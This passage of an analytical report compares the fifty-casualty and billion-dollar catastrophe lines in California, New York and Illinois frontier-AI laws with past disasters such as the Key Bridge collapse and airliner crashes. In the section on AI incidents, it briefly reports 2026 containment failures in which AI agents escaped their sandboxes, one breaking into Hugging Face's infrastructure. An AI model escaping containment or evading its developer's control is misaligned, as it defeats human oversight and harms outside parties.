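# Past technological disasters measured against the fifty-casualty and billion-dollar lines in AI law

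## What the fifty-casualty and billion-dollar lines say

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the dangers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and all three laws measure a catastrophe by the same two numbers. A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. Legislators wrote these numbers for AI, but readers can also use them to check whether an air crash or a chemical explosion was large enough to meet either threshold.

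The laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### The California wording

California's Senate Bill 53 came first, becoming law on September 29, 2025, and the other two states followed it closely. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Section 22757.11 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size.

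SB 53's casualty line is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so an incident needs at least 51 casualties to cross it. On the plain reading, the dead and the seriously injured count toward one total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The act does not define "serious injury". Other parts of it use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", also without definitions, and it is unclear whether the drafters meant three different things.

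An incident that hurts nobody can still qualify under the dollar line if it causes more than one billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property". The act defines property as "tangible or intangible". In ordinary legal usage, intangible property includes patents, copyrights, money in a bank account and shares in a company.

Under Section 22757.16, a loss in the value of equity does not count toward the billion-dollar line. The definition of property is so broad that, without this exclusion, someone could have argued that shareholders had lost property when a bad week on the stock market erased a billion dollars of a large company's value. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million worth of a company's equipment and data, and its shares then fall in value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

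Finally, the act also leaves "a single incident" undefined. Both lines apply incident by incident. A very strict reading might attach the phrase to the property damage alone, but the list of things the model must have done depends on the same phrase, so the casualty half of the definition would then have no connection to a model's behavior. It is harder to decide where one incident stops and the next begins, so a test of real disasters needs explicit counting rules.

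The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The act excludes some risks, including those from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

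The lines define a kind of risk, and most of the act's duties apply before anyone gets hurt. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The act covers actual harm under a second term, "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failures such as not reporting, making false statements or ignoring their own plans, but crossing one of the lines is not itself an offense.

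### New York and Illinois

New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same two figures in section 1420, covers "tangible or intangible" property just as broadly, and includes the equity rule in section 1423. That rule is now in the state's code, where the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

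Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state senate's engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats both figures in section 5 and the equity rule in section 25(c). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

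| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty line | More than 50 people | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |
| Dollar line | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Equity rule | Section 22757.16 | Section 1423 | Section 25(c) |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
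| First official summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The three states' agreement on a number is closer to one judgment copied twice than to three separate judgments. The original, SB 53, also changed during drafting. An analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly describes an earlier version with a casualty line of more than 100 people and a dollar line that covered damage to "rights in money or property". In a later Assembly analysis, the casualty line is 50 and the dollar line covers only damage to, or loss of, property. The billion-dollar figure did not change.

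### Numbers that stay put

SB 53 does not adjust the billion-dollar line for inflation, so the line falls in real terms as prices rise.

The act provides for some of its other numbers to change. Under section 22757.14, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The review therefore covers the computing threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million. It does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", and neither harm figure appears in the three definitions under review. The drafters evidently expected the computing threshold to become outdated. The billion-dollar harm figure will also become outdated, though more slowly, and no official is required to review it.

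Agencies in New York and Illinois have slightly more room to suggest changes to the harm figures. Their yearly reports must include any recommended updates to the law as a whole, which could extend to those figures. In all three states a recommendation is only advice, and the legislature would have to pass an amendment to put it into effect.

### The October 2026 draft federal bill

A draft federal AI safety bill would give the same figures a much larger role. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating the draft confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, the draft would let the government block a model only where the risk is foreseeable and imminent and involves more than $1 billion in damage, or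 death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list is shorter than California's, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and several crimes besides hacking.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the draft as requiring the court to decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The court would also have to weigh the harm that the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim adds that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress passed it in that form, the fifty-casualty and billion-dollar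 lines would remain in federal law after the state laws they came from had been overridden.

Press accounts of the draft can lose its exact wording. The summary line on Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) mentions "killing or injuring more than 50 people", without the word "serious", so 51 minor injuries would be enough. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) switches between "more than 50" and "50 or more", and jokes that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths are apparently not a problem. Under the California wording, exactly $1 billion in damage and exactly 50 deaths would not meet the thresholds either.

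Safety advocates attacked the draft mostly because it would make it hard to block a model and would override state laws, but they also objected to the thresholds. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the company had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" for its threshold, but conceded that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Anthropic promised new language on preemption but only further discussion of the thresholds.

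Mowshowitz thinks the figures were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and an industry that wanted them higher, and that the complaint that they are too high is valid now and was equally valid before. The California numbers may also transfer poorly because the draft bill would use them for a different purpose. In SB 53 they determine which risks a developer has to study and write about, so setting the line too low mainly creates extra paperwork. In the draft bill they would determine whether the government may stop a model at all, so setting the line too high would leave officials unable to use this power against a model that they expected to kill 40 people. A legislature could reasonably want different figures for the two purposes, so California's use of these numbers is not enough reason to adopt them in the draft bill.

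### AI incidents so far

Serious AI incidents had occurred by late 2026. In August, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) co-hosted an event on a run of containment failures, in which AI agents got out of the restricted environments their developers had put them in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had all disclosed such failures in the preceding weeks. In a July case, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names two more incidents from 2026, a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of code for the Ruby programming language, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

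None of these has a publicly known toll, in people or property, that would put it over either line. Nobody has publicly shown that any AI incident has reached 51 deaths and serious injuries or a billion dollars in property damage. This doesn't establish that none has, because losses from a computer breach can take a long time to surface, and no official body appears to have added them up.

California's first official summary of critical safety incidents is not due until 2027, and the other two states' summaries come later. All will be anonymized and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from public records laws. Some incidents may never be counted, because under all three laws a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that injures nobody must qualify another way, for instance if the model deceived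 its developer in a manner that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI warns that state laws "may be ill-equipped" for events like the one at Hugging Face.

### Why measure older disasters

SB 53 opens with sixteen legislative findings, and none of them explains why the line is 50 people rather than 20 or 500, or why it is a billion dollars. AI itself offers little evidence about whether disasters that cross these lines are rare or happen most years. That evidence has to come from disasters involving other technologies, meaning those that begin with the failure or misuse of something people built.

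Comparing past disasters with the two thresholds can show which kinds cross the casualty line, which cross only the dollar line, and which do great harm but cross neither because the harm is spread over thousands of separate events. It can also supply base rates, meaning how often events of a given size occur in a stated population over a stated time. Anyone who argues that the thresholds are too high or too low is assuming something about how common such events are, and base rates can help check that assumption.

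AI may fail more or less often than airliners or chemical plants, and in different ways, so their base rates are not forecasts for AI. None of these disasters would fall under the statutes either. An airliner crash that kills 150 people is far over the casualty line, but SB 53 would apply only if a frontier model had done one of the things on the law's list.

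## How to test a past disaster against the lines

The test has five steps: fix the boundaries of the incident, count the deaths and serious injuries, choose how to measure the damage in money, convert that amount to a single year's dollars, and record the result. Most steps involve a choice that the statutes leave open. Each defensible set of choices is a "reading" of the disaster. Running the test under every reading shows whether the choices affect the result, and often they don't.

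### Step 1: Fix the incident

The narrowest definition of an incident is one physical event, such as a crash or an explosion. The widest is all harm from a common cause, such as every death from a faulty car part. The narrow definition is the better default because, in ordinary English, a hundred crashes over five years are a hundred incidents, even if the same part failed each time. Harm from separate events with a common cause is accumulated harm and should be tallied separately.

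A wider boundary makes more sense when one act does damage in many places at once. Malicious software that wrecks computers in sixty countries in an afternoon is more naturally counted as one incident than as thousands. A workable rule is to count harms as one incident if a single trigger caused them and no new accident happened in between.

Harm can also occur in stages. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Baltimore collapse, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), describes two older cases. In September 2001, barges knocked down two sections of the Queen Isabella Causeway in Texas, and a third section fell later that day. In May 2002, barges brought down 503 feet of an interstate highway bridge in Oklahoma, and drivers kept going over the edge until someone stopped the traffic. Under the rule above, each case is one incident.

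### Step 2: Count the people

The first step is to count the deaths, either identified or excess. Identified deaths are those of named people that an authority has attributed to the event. Anyone can check such a list, but it may leave out people who died indirectly, such as patients whose medical equipment lost power in a blackout. Excess deaths are a statistical estimate of deaths above the expected number. They can include indirect deaths, but the estimate depends on how the statistician calculated the expected number. Identified deaths are the safer default, with excess deaths as a second count where a good estimate exists.

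Then add the seriously injured, borrowing a definition because the AI laws give none. The NTSB uses the international aviation criteria for every kind of transport accident, which makes them a convenient choice. Under these criteria, a non-fatal injury is serious if it does any of the following:

- requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury
- breaks a bone (the underlying regulation excepts simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose)
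- causes severe bleeding, or severe nerve, muscle or tendon damage
- involves an internal organ
- involves second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5% of the body

This is a fairly low threshold. A broken wrist or a small second-degree burn meets it, but a court could well require something worse before calling an injury serious.

Many disaster records give only a number of "injured", which may include people with scratches. The deaths-only test ignores injuries and requires more than 50 deaths. Any incident that passes is over the casualty line, but one that fails may still be over it once serious injuries are counted. When a ship hit Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980, 35 people died, so the incident fails the deaths-only test. It would be over the casualty line only if at least 16 other people were seriously injured.

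### Step 3: Choose a money count

The published cost of a disaster is usually one of three figures. Property loss, the narrowest, is the cost of repairing or replacing what was damaged, destroyed or taken. Direct economic loss adds business interruption and emergency spending. Total cost is everything paid because of the event, including clean-up, compensation, recalls and fines.

Property loss is closest to the statutory wording, so it should be the main reading. Direct economic loss should also be recorded, partly because the laws cover intangible property, and a lawyer might argue that lost business income is a loss of such property. Total cost is often the easiest to find, since companies publish what they have paid, but it includes fines and legal bills, which aren't damage to anyone's property. It is most useful as a ceiling, because if the total is below a billion dollars, the narrower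 counts must be too.

Official damage figures can include other costs. The NTSB puts damage to the Oklahoma bridge at $30.1 million, but that includes the cost of running detours. Including it doesn't change the result at $30 million, but it could for a loss close to $1 billion.

### Step 4: Convert the dollars

The original documents use dollars of the time, and those figures need no further assumptions. Today's dollars are better for comparing old disasters with a line that legislators drew in 2025, because $400 million bought far more in 1980 than it does now. The best approach is to use one recent year's dollars throughout and note any case where dollars of the time would give a different answer.

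Multiplying a loss by the price index for the chosen year and dividing by the index for the year of the loss converts it to the chosen year's prices. The choice of index can matter a lot. The Maryland Transportation Authority (2025), which owned the Key Bridge, cites a federal estimate that highway construction costs rose about 72% in five years, much faster than consumer prices. At that rate, a bridge that cost $600 million to build five years ago would cost $1.03 billion now. It is better to use a construction index for the cost of replacing a structure and a consumer index for mixed losses.

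Sometimes the choice of price index cannot change the result. The repair estimate for the Sunshine Skyway was about $30 million, so prices would have to rise more than thirtyfold for it to reach $1 billion.

### Step 5: Record the result

An incident needs to cross only one of the two lines. There are four possible results, shown here with invented examples.

| Result | When it applies | Example |
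|---|---|---|
| Crosses on every reading | Every reading puts the incident over at least one line | An airliner crash kills 150 people |
| Crosses on some readings | The answer depends on a choice made in steps 1 to 4 | A fire destroys $700 million of machinery and halts $600 million of production |
| Misses both lines | No reading puts the incident over either line | An explosion kills 12 people and wrecks a $40 million plant |
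| Cannot be settled from the record | A missing number could change the answer | An explosion kills 38 people and injures 200, but nobody recorded how badly |

The second and fourth results are easy to confuse. More research can settle the last example, because hospital records might show how many of the 200 had serious injuries. It won't settle the factory fire, because the facts are already known and what remains unclear is what the law means by "property". It also helps to note which line the incident crossed and which choice decided the result.

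### The Key Bridge collapse

In the early hours of March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river within seconds. The incident's boundary is easy to determine because there was only one collision.

Six highway workers died and a seventh survived with serious injuries, so the casualty count is seven. A member of the ship's crew had minor injuries. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) mentions two injured people without saying how badly they were hurt, but even a count of eight is far below 51. The toll could have been much higher, but the test counts only harm that happened. About 34,000 vehicles crossed the bridge on an average day, and it was clear of traffic only 48 seconds before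 the ship struck, because police had stopped cars from entering.

The property loss is harder to judge. Damage to the ship was just over $18 million and the NTSB has no figure for the cargo, so the total depends almost entirely on the bridge. Early outside estimates were below the billion-dollar line. The consultancy J.S. Held reported a replacement cost of $400 million to $800 million "or higher", and The Baltimore Sun's *Key Bridge collapse could be largest-ever financial maritime loss* (2024) put rebuilding in the high hundreds of millions.

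Official estimates of the cost of rebuilding Baltimore's Key Bridge have all been above the billion-dollar line. The first, made less than two weeks after the collapse, was $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion. In November 2025 the state raised this to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Estimate to Rebuild Baltimore’s Key Bridge Doubles to $5 Billion* (2025). By June 2026 there were reports of a price near $9 billion. In States Newsroom's *Transportation officials hold firm on $5.2 billion price tag* (2026), Maryland's transportation secretary rejects those numbers, and the contractor, Kiewit, says a reported $9.1 billion figure did not come from the company.

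The lowest official estimate is probably the best measure of the property loss. Bruce Gartner, who runs the Maryland Transportation Authority, told legislators that it was based on the 1970s-era bridge, with no design work done. It is therefore rough, but it is for a bridge similar to the one that fell. The later figure is for a better bridge, with a longer main span, taller towers and protective fenders larger than a football field. Rising prices explain only part of the increase. Raising the first estimate by the full 72% brings it to only $2.9 billion to $3.3 billion, so at least another billion dollars must come from the improved design or from mistakes in the first estimate.

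The Key Bridge may have been worth less than the cost of replacing it. According to the law firm Wilson Elser, when a ship destroys a structure, US courts look for its market value, and where that is hard to establish, they consider evidence such as replacement cost less depreciation. The bridge had stood for 47 years. Assuming a 100-year lifespan and an even loss of value, it was still worth 53% of its replacement cost, or about $0.9 billion to $1.0 billion on the first official estimate. With a 75-year lifespan, the range is about $0.6 billion to $0.7 billion. These lifespans are only illustrations, but they show that an old structure can cost well over a billion dollars to replace and still be worth less than a billion.

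The port's lost business belongs in direct economic loss. Wreckage blocked the main channel, which did not fully reopen until June 10, eleven weeks after the collapse. No firm total exists for what shippers, port workers and local firms lost. Maryland also lost tolls and taxes, but it put no overall value on its claims, according to a Lloyd's List tally of the legal claims. Tolls alone are unlikely to have reached a billion dollars. To earn that much before the new bridge is due in late 2030, the old one would have had to collect about $410,000 a day, or $12 per vehicle, and only a tenth of the vehicles were trucks. Emergency spending was smaller still. The federal government claimed $103.1 million for its response, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*, and accepted slightly less.

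Legal figures are a poor guide to the size of the loss. The ship's owner and operator tried to cap their liability at $43.7 million, the estimated value of the ship after the disaster, but settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion in May 2026. That sum covers environmental harm, lost tolls and wider economic losses as well as the bridge, and the state agreed to it after considering how much insurance the companies had. WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reports that the companies may recover some of the money. The Justice Department's *Indian and Singapore Corporations and Company Official Charged* announces a criminal indictment that alleges an economic loss of at least $5 billion. That allegation has yet to be tested at trial, which WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* reports is set for October 2027.

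| Figure | Amount | What it measures | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ship | Over $18 million | Property loss | No |
| First official estimate for the bridge | $1.7–1.9 billion | Property loss | Yes |
| The same, less depreciation | About $0.6–1.0 billion | Value of the old bridge | Probably not |
| Official estimate, November 2025 | $4.3–5.2 billion | Property loss plus improvements | Yes |
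| Federal response | $103.1 million claimed | Emergency spending | No |
| Port's lost business | No firm total | Business interruption | Unknown |
| Maryland's settlement | $2.25 billion | Compensation | Yes |
| Loss alleged in the indictment | At least $5 billion | Economic loss, not broken down | Yes |

The Key Bridge collapse falls below the casualty line on every reading. It crosses the dollar line on all three money counts if the bridge is priced at its replacement cost, and general inflation since 2024 is too small to change that. It may fall short if the bridge is priced at its depreciated value. The collapse is therefore classed as "crosses on some readings", although it crosses on most of them. Someone who read only the web summary of the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* might have chosen "cannot be settled", because that page still lists the replacement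 cost as unavailable, but the full report gives the figure.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake to make is to mix total cost with property loss. The $2.25 billion settlement can't be added to the $5.2 billion estimate, because much of the settlement is meant to pay for the same bridge. Adding up the claims would also count the bridge twice, because Baltimore's city government sought the cost of replacing it too, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. In August 2026 a judge dismissed most of the remaining claims but let some for physical damage continue, including one for a city water main, according to The Maritime Executive. Maritime law thus distinguishes physical damage from other economic loss. This resembles the distinction between property loss and the wider counts, but a court interpreting the AI laws would not have to follow it.

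Another error is to count a fall in a company's share price, which the equity rule excludes. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about repair bills, fines and lost sales, so adding the fall to those costs would count them twice.

Many lists of disasters use "50 or more" deaths as a category, so readers can easily count a disaster with exactly 50 deaths as having more than 50. Anyone applying the deaths-only test to such a list has to look up those cases and remove them.

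Famous cases are a poor guide to how often disasters cross the lines. The Baltimore bridge collapse caused a billion-dollar loss, but the three older collapses in the NTSB's report killed 35, 8 and 14 people, and the two with a published cost came to about $30 million each. Finding out how common large disasters are requires a complete list of events of a given kind, including the obscure ones.

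## How often airliner crashes kill more than fifty people

Airliner crashes are among the easiest disasters to test against the casualty line, because each is a single event, airlines know who was on board, and several organizations keep worldwide records. From January 2015 through September 2026, 21 crashes each killed more than 50 people. From 2016 to 2025, there were an average of 1.8 such crashes a year, or about one for every 20 million flights.

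### What the count includes

The count covers civil airliners on passenger or cargo flights, whether scheduled or chartered. It includes shootdowns, bombings and crashes a pilot caused on purpose, because the test is about size, regardless of motive. Death tolls include people killed on the ground or in another aircraft.

Industry statistics are narrower. For 2025, the Aviation Safety Network's database shows 12 fatal airliner accidents, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts eight. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counts four in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, and Airbus (2026) counts three. IATA's count rose by one from 2024, while the other three fell.

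Crash counts differ mostly in how they treat small aircraft and unscheduled flights. The Aviation Safety Network includes any model certified to carry more than 14 passengers, while ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights by airplanes above 5,700 kg. Crashes that kill more than 50 people nearly always involve large aircraft full of passengers, so the choice of definition affects their count much less.

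Attacks are a bigger problem. IATA shows 125 deaths on board for all of 2020, but Iranian missiles killed 176 people on a Ukrainian airliner that January, so its total evidently leaves out the shootdown, one of the largest crashes of the decade.

The main count excludes military transports because the main industry statistics leave out most military flights and a full list is hard to assemble. Including them would add at least two crashes, and probably several more. An Algerian Air Force Il-76 crashed in April 2018, killing 257 people. The Aviation Safety Network left it out of that year's airliner total, according to a release that 50skyshades reposted. Including military transports would have raised the year's total from 15 fatal accidents and 556 deaths to 25 accidents and 917 deaths.

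The other military case is the largest crash found for 2026. On March 23, a Colombian C-130 crashed soon after takeoff from Puerto Leguízamo, near the border with Peru. The crash killed 69 people, enough to cross the casualty line without counting the 57 injured, according to Reuters' *Colombia military plane crash killed 69, armed forces say* (2026). DW's *At least 69 killed in Colombia military plane crash* (2026) gives a slightly higher number of people on board but the same number of deaths.

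### The crashes since 2015

| Year | Crashes | Flights, with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | Germanwings 9525 (150, deliberate act by the co-pilot); Trigana Air 267 (54); Metrojet 9268 (224, bomb) |
| 2016 | 3 | Flydubai 981 (62); EgyptAir 804 (66); LaMia 2933 (71) |
| 2017 | 0 | |
| 2018 | 5 | Saratov 703 (71); Iran Aseman 3704 (66); US-Bangla 211 (51); Cubana 972 (112); Lion Air 610 (189) |
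| 2019 | 1 | Ethiopian 302 (157) |
| 2020 | 2 | Ukraine International 752 (176, shootdown); Pakistan International 8303 (98) |
| 2021 | 1 | Sriwijaya Air 182 (62) |
| 2022 | 1 | China Eastern 5735 (132) |
| 2023 | 1 | Yeti Airlines 691 (72) |
| 2024 | 2 | Voepass 2283 (62); Jeju Air 2216 (179) |
| 2025 | 2 | Potomac collision (67); Air India 171 (260) |
| 2026, to September 30 | 0 | |

Without the bombing, the shootdown and the Germanwings crash, the total would be 18. It could fall further because the causes of some crashes remain uncertain, although death tolls are usually much more certain. Authorities have released final reports on only about 41% of fatal airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

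Air India 171 is the deadliest crash on the list. The Boeing 787 hit a building shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London on June 12, 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The engines failed, and an interim report found that the fuel control switches had moved to "cutoff", according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026). On September 1, 2026, India's aviation minister said the final report was expected soon, according to IANS's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026). The crash is far over the casualty line regardless of why the switches moved.

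No cargo flight is on the list, because freighters carry few people. The crash of a UPS cargo plane in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025 killed all three crew members and 12 people on the ground. It also injured 22 people, so it would be below the fifty-casualty line even if every injury had been serious.

The number of airliner deaths varies widely from year to year. BBC's *Sharp rise in air crash deaths in 2018* gives 44 for 2017 and 556 for 2018. The five crashes in the table account for 489 of the 2018 deaths, or 88%. When a few crashes cause most of the deaths, deaths can rise even as fatal accidents fall. By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from ten to four between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, mostly because of Air India 171.

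If airliner crashes that kill more than fifty people happened at random, at an average of 1.8 a year, about one year in six would have none. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that flying has become safer.

### The chance per flight

Airlines made an average of 36.9 million flights a year from 2016 to 2025, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). Over those ten years, there were 369 million flights and 18 crashes that killed more than 50 people, or one such crash per 20.5 million flights. A person who took one flight every day would expect to be in such a crash about once in 56,000 years. But airlines make so many flights that at least one of these crashes happened in ten of the eleven years from 2015 to 2025.

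Sources also count flights differently, so the figure is approximate. For 2025, Airbus estimates 35.2 million flights and IATA 38.7 million, about 10% more. Leaving out the 2020 shootdown, the only known attack in the ten-year period, changes the rate to one in 22 million flights. Neither choice makes much difference.

### The long-run trend

Large crashes used to be far more common. From 1983 to 1985, at least 24 crashes and attacks on airliners killed more than 50 people each, 13 of them in 1985. That is an average of eight a year. The recent average is less than a quarter of that, even though airlines now make many more flights.

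Fatal accidents of all sizes have followed the same path:

- Scroll.in's *Number of deaths in aircraft crashes rose sharply in 2018, says report* quotes the Aviation Safety Network's chief executive, Harro Ranter, who said that 2018 would have had 64 fatal accidents at the accident rate of 2000. It had 15.
- Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* shows a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate over two decades, while departures rose by more than 20%.
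- IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Crashes with more than 50 deaths also seem to have become rarer within the past decade. There were 11 from 2016 to 2020, or about one per 18 million flights, and seven from 2021 to 2025, or about one per 25 million. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance, but the decline fits the longer trend.

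Counts of all accidents, fatal or not, are harder to compare over time. An event can qualify as an accident in IATA's statistics by causing more than $1 million in damage, or 10% of the aircraft's insured value if that is lower. IATA has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so its counts now include less severe accidents than they used to, which hides some of the improvement in safety. Inflation also lowers the real value of the billion-dollar line in the AI laws, but it does not affect the casualty line.

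### The United States

US airlines went more than 23 years without a crash that killed more than 50 people. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on November 12, 2001, killing 265. The next crash to kill more than 50 was on January 29, 2025, when a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

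Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that long. North American airlines made about 9.5 million flights in 2025, judging by IATA's accident numbers and rates. At the world's recent rate, that many flights a year would produce a crash with more than 50 deaths roughly every two years, or around ten over the whole gap. The comparison is rough because the 9.5 million includes Canadian airlines and traffic varied over the period. But the world's rate was higher in the 2000s, so the expected number was probably higher too.

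The worldwide base rate for airliners also averages over operators from regions whose fatality risks differ by a factor of more than forty. IATA calculates fatality risk by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half a crash. For 2021–2025, the risk per million flights was 0.04 in North America, 0.12 worldwide and 1.83 in Africa.

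### Crashes close to the casualty line

Two US crashes during the gap each killed or seriously injured exactly 50 people, one fewer than needed to cross the casualty line. Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. By the NTSB's count, all 49 people on board and one person in the house died, and two others escaped from the house with minor injuries. Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killed 49 of the 50 people on board and seriously injured the other.

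Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crosses the fifty-casualty line only if serious injuries count along with deaths. The South Korean airline's Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco in July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died, and the NTSB's final report lists serious injuries to 40 passengers and nine crew members, for a total of 52 casualties.

Whether Asiana 214 crosses the fifty-casualty line depends on how a serious injury is defined. The count above uses the aviation definition. A stricter one that excluded two of the 49 serious injuries would lower the total to 50, too few to cross the line.

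The 21 crashes in the table are a minimum for the casualty line, because other crashes may cross it once serious injuries count:

- Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 crashed in December 2024 after a Russian missile damaged it. It killed 38 of the 67 people on board, so 13 serious injuries among the 29 survivors would be enough.
- Turbulence on Singapore Airlines Flight 321 in May 2024 killed one person and injured 104. It would cross if at least 50 of those injuries were serious.

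US-Bangla 211 is the closest case that passes on deaths alone. Flight Safety Foundation lists 51 deaths for it, the smallest number that qualifies.

### Why most crashes miss the dollar line

An airliner costs much less than a billion dollars. Boeing's last published list price for a new 787-8, the model that crashed at Ahmedabad, was about $250 million, and airlines usually pay well below list price. Even at list price, a crash would have to destroy more than four 787-8s to cross the billion-dollar line. Older and smaller aircraft, such as the ATR turboprops in several of the crashes above, are worth far less.

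Compensation to the families of the dead can exceed the price of the aircraft, but it is part of a crash's total cost, not its property loss. Damage on the ground counts as property loss. It is usually modest, though it was enormous in the September 11 attacks, when hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center. An ordinary crash that destroyed a new 787 would also have to destroy at least $750 million worth of buildings or other property to reach a billion dollars in property loss.

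Broader counts of a crash's financial losses can be much larger if the crash leads regulators to ground other aircraft of the same model, as they did after Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302.

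## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed into a field southeast of Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to one faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

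Each crash far exceeds the casualty line on deaths alone. The dollar line is harder to judge because most of the cost came from the worldwide grounding that followed.

### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It used the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added MCAS to compensate by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

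The original version worked like this:

1. MCAS could activate only if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was high.
2. It then moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction for up to about ten seconds.
3. Pilots could interrupt and reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after they released those switches, MCAS could activate again if the measured angle was still high.
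5. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving them a wheel to turn by hand.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would keep activating, and each activation would add to any nose-down movement the pilots had not yet reversed.

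### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left sensor with one that was misaligned by 21 degrees, and their installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew regained control with the cutout switches and continued the flight, a decision that Indonesian investigators called "highly unusual", according to FlightGlobal. The crew's fault report did not mention the switches or the stick shaker, which had been vibrating the control column to warn of a stall.

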